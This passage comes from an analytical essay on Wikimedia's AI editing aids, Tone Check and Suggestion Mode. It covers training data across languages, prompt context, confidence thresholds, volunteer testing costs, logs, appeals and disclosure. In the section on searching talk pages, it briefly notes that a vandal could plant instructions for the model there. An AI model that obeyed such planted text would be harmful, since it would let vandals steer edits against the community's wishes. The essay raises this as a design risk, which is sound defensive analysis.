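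Baigutanova and colleagues had enough data to train a model on five languages, all European. They acknowledge that applying the result elsewhere might be "a type of cultural imposition" on smaller communities. The model did about as well in Portuguese, Persian and Italian as in its training languages, but worse in Chinese and Japanese.

Tone Check has a similar problem. It supports 17 languages, and staff want about 1,000 labelled samples for each new one. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Language expansion for Tone Check model* favours wikis with detailed written policies and organised records of biased text. This is a sensible way to get reliable data, but the communities with the fewest written rules will wait longest or get a model that has learned other communities' rules. The Foundation's human rights impact assessment of AI, published in September 2025, raised a related concern that in-house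 tools could amplify existing gaps in whose knowledge Wikipedia represents. It described possible harms that the assessors had not observed.

Fine-tuning makes responsibility clearer. A platform that uses a generic model can say that it never chose the model's idea of puffery, but the Foundation chose the 2,000 edits. It also has to keep choosing new edits, because a model trained on old ones won't reflect a new guideline until somebody retrains it.

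### Telling the model more

A platform that keeps a generic model can put more into the prompt, most obviously its policy and worked examples. Both did little for accuracy in the neutrality experiment, and Spotify's test showed how sensitive verdicts can be to a policy's wording, though the models in both studies are now old.

Explicit exceptions, such as the one for quotations, are more promising. The engineers could add that exception to the prompt, then test whether the model follows it on 50 quotations. But they can't include every exception, because models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows. The platform remains responsible for what the prompt leaves out.

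The evidence for showing a model the surrounding text is better. Baigutanova and colleagues first gave their model a single sentence, then added the language, the section title, and the sentences before and after. These additions raised the AUC by 0.111, which is most of the gap between the best prompted model and the trained one. This combination also worked better than the others they tried, including ones with the whole paragraph. They tested this on a trained model, so a generic model might benefit more or less.

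Training a model doesn't automatically give it this context. The Wikimedia Foundation's *ToneCheck.js* sends the text under review, the page title and the language, but leaves the field for the original text empty. Tone Check therefore lacks this context just as the hackathon prototype does, even though its model was trained on Wikipedia edits. The model could learn from those edits that editors usually object to "legendary", but not that they agreed last month to keep the word in a particular article.

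To use past discussions, a platform would need software that searches the talk page and its archives for anything about the passage and adds what it finds to the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for editing suggestions. It would probably prevent some bad ones, such as a suggestion to delete a French town's Breton name after editors had agreed to keep it.

The search would bring its own problems, though. Old talk pages can be too long for a single request to the model, so the software would have to choose which comments to include. It might choose an agreement that editors later overturned, or a long, eloquent post by someone who lost the argument. A vandal could also leave instructions for the model on the talk page. Longer prompts also cost more. The platform would be responsible for the search, and could show editors which comments the model had received.

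A much simpler kind of memory might do more good. The tool could keep a list of rejected suggestions and stop repeating them, without using a language model. On another call recorded in the Wikimedia Foundation's notes, volunteers worried that a suggestion could keep coming back after someone had reverted it. One editor could accept it, another undo it, and the tool offer it to the next person, more or less starting an edit war. Somebody would still have to decide how many rejections are enough to block a suggestion and how much the passage must change before the tool tries again.

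### What can volunteers control?

On the same call, volunteers said they thought Suggestion Mode was safe to offer as an optional feature because individual suggestions could be configured. How reassuring this is depends on what the settings cover.

For Tone Check, each wiki can set the confidence threshold, exclude certain types of page and choose which accounts see warnings. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable volunteers to explicitly configure how Tone Check behaves on a per* (2025) also lists three settings that staff had not built: exempting particular pages, exempting particular words, and running the model silently so that it only tags edits. An engineer thought a list of exempt words would be easy to add and could handle cases like "Best Western", the hotel chain, but didn't think it was feasible to tune the model to each wiki's conventions. Volunteers can therefore reduce the number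 of warnings or exclude some articles, but they can't change the standard of neutral writing that the model applies.

The threshold is the most useful of these settings because it puts a number on the trade-off between false flags and missed problems. By the formula given earlier, setting it to 0.8 means treating a false flag as four times as bad as a missed problem, if the model's confidence is accurate. A community that disagrees with that weighting can choose another threshold.

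The same confidence threshold can have different effects in different languages. In samples prepared for volunteers, the passages that the model flagged had an average confidence of 0.82 in Italian but only 0.58 in Latvian, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable volunteer evaluation of Tone Check model in additional languages*. At a threshold of 0.8, Latvian editors would see very few warnings, and they might assume that their articles had few problems. Volunteers can't set a threshold sensibly unless staff show them what each setting would flag and miss in real passages from their own wiki.

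To reach more edits, staff considered lowering the threshold during the 2025 experiment, but decided that this would spoil the results. They rightly planned a separate experiment instead.

### What does community testing cost?

Setting a threshold requires labelled cases, which take work to produce. For the languages it added in 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation aimed for at least three volunteers per language, each checking at least 30 edits from a set of 150. Many samples were useless. Some Hebrew samples only added references and many Arabic ones only added categories, so there was no tone to judge. Volunteers also reported trouble in Polish, Dutch, German and Latvian, and staff eventually switched from their labelling tool to plain spreadsheets.

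Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. If volunteers agree with 80% of the verdicts on 150 edits, the true rate could easily be from about 74% to 86%. With 1,000 edits, the range narrows to about 77% to 83%. But if three people each spent a minute judging every one of the 1,000 edits, it would take 50 hours of volunteer work for one language and one kind of suggestion.

Staff can save volunteers some of this work by checking first. For Tone Check, they reviewed about 300 edits before asking anyone else. They also wrote down in advance that they would pause the rollout if the share of people who finished their edits fell by 20% or more, if reverts or blocks rose, or if nothing improved. Setting these conditions beforehand takes almost no effort and makes a bad result much harder to explain away later.

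### Switches, logs and appeals

Suggestion Mode shows its riskier, experimental suggestions only to editors who turn them on. Editors used to need a special web address or a script to see them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Introduce a way to enable "experimental" suggestions* describes a designer's July 2026 proposal for a checkbox in each user's preferences, off by default. A different icon and a line of text would mark the suggestions as experimental. Keeping them off by default protects newcomers, but editors who tick a box under "Developer tools" are hardly typical, so their reactions may not predict anyone else's.

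Logs help patrollers and researchers see what a tool has done. The Wikimedia Foundation tags edits in which the Tone Check model detects biased language. These tags could also influence patrollers, since the coloured flags on edits that looked damaging strongly affected what volunteers undid. A good log would record the suggestion, whether the editor accepted it unchanged, and the model and prompt versions.

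Anyone who disagrees with a Suggestion Mode card can choose "Report a problem" from its menu. In the first version, this opens a public discussion page on mediawiki.org, where they can write a report. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to add a built-in form next, and to attach the exact passage and the kind of suggestion automatically in a third version. Until then, staff have to rely on the person to describe what they saw. Everyone can see the complaints on a central page, but to make one, an editor from a small Wikipedia has to leave their own site and probably write in another language.

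| Measure | Main cost | Whose responsibility it makes clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on cases that volunteers have labelled | Many hours of volunteer work in each language, again after major changes | The platform's, if it launches a tool that did badly |
| Threshold set by the community | More missed problems or more false flags | The community's for the trade-off, if staff showed it the likely results |
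| Switches for each kind of suggestion | Administrators' time, and some useful suggestions lost | The platform's for the defaults, the community's for informed changes |
| Abstaining when the model is unsure | Missed problems, and silence that looks like approval | The platform's for deciding how sure is sure enough |
| Fixed model version | Slower improvements, and the expense of running old versions | The platform's for each upgrade |
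| Public prompts | Staff time, and some help for people who want to evade the tool | The platform's for its instructions, the provider's for defaults that remain |
| Logs | Storage, privacy risks and possible prejudice against tagged edits | The editor's for changes they made, the platform's for the words it supplied |
| Appeals | Staff and volunteer time to answer them | The platform's for how long a known fault lasts |

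Of the options on this list, publishing the prompts would probably bring the most benefit for the effort. A volunteer who knows the Manual of Style could have noticed in a few minutes that the prompt didn't exempt quotations. People could use a published prompt to evade the tool, but most of the prompt's content is already in Wikipedia's public policies.

All of these measures need somebody to use them. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024) built a tool, described in *ORES-Inspect*, that lets volunteers check the performance of an older Wikipedia model. They point out that such audits are difficult because people have different priorities and the evidence is technically complex. If a wiki has only five regular editors, they may not have time for any of this.

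### How much should the card disclose?

Tone Check's cards carry the line "Identified using a BERT model" and link to the local version of the neutrality policy. This is more than the basic disclosure that the Wikimedia Foundation's interface guidance requires for editing suggestions.

However, the guidance requires a label and a disclaimer when a model generates content, and it is unclear whether this covers replacement sentences, which are both editing suggestions and generated text. Applying the stricter rule to any card that supplies new wording would be safer, since the card about the treasurer could have passed as a routine copyedit.

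Disclosure is easy, and it makes clear that the platform's software produced the suggestion. But most newcomers don't know what "BERT" is, and a general warning didn't protect people from slanted autocomplete. The guidance also recommends showing the model's confidence where appropriate and explaining what may be wrong, which is a better idea. A card about puffery could simply say, "This word may be fine in a quotation."
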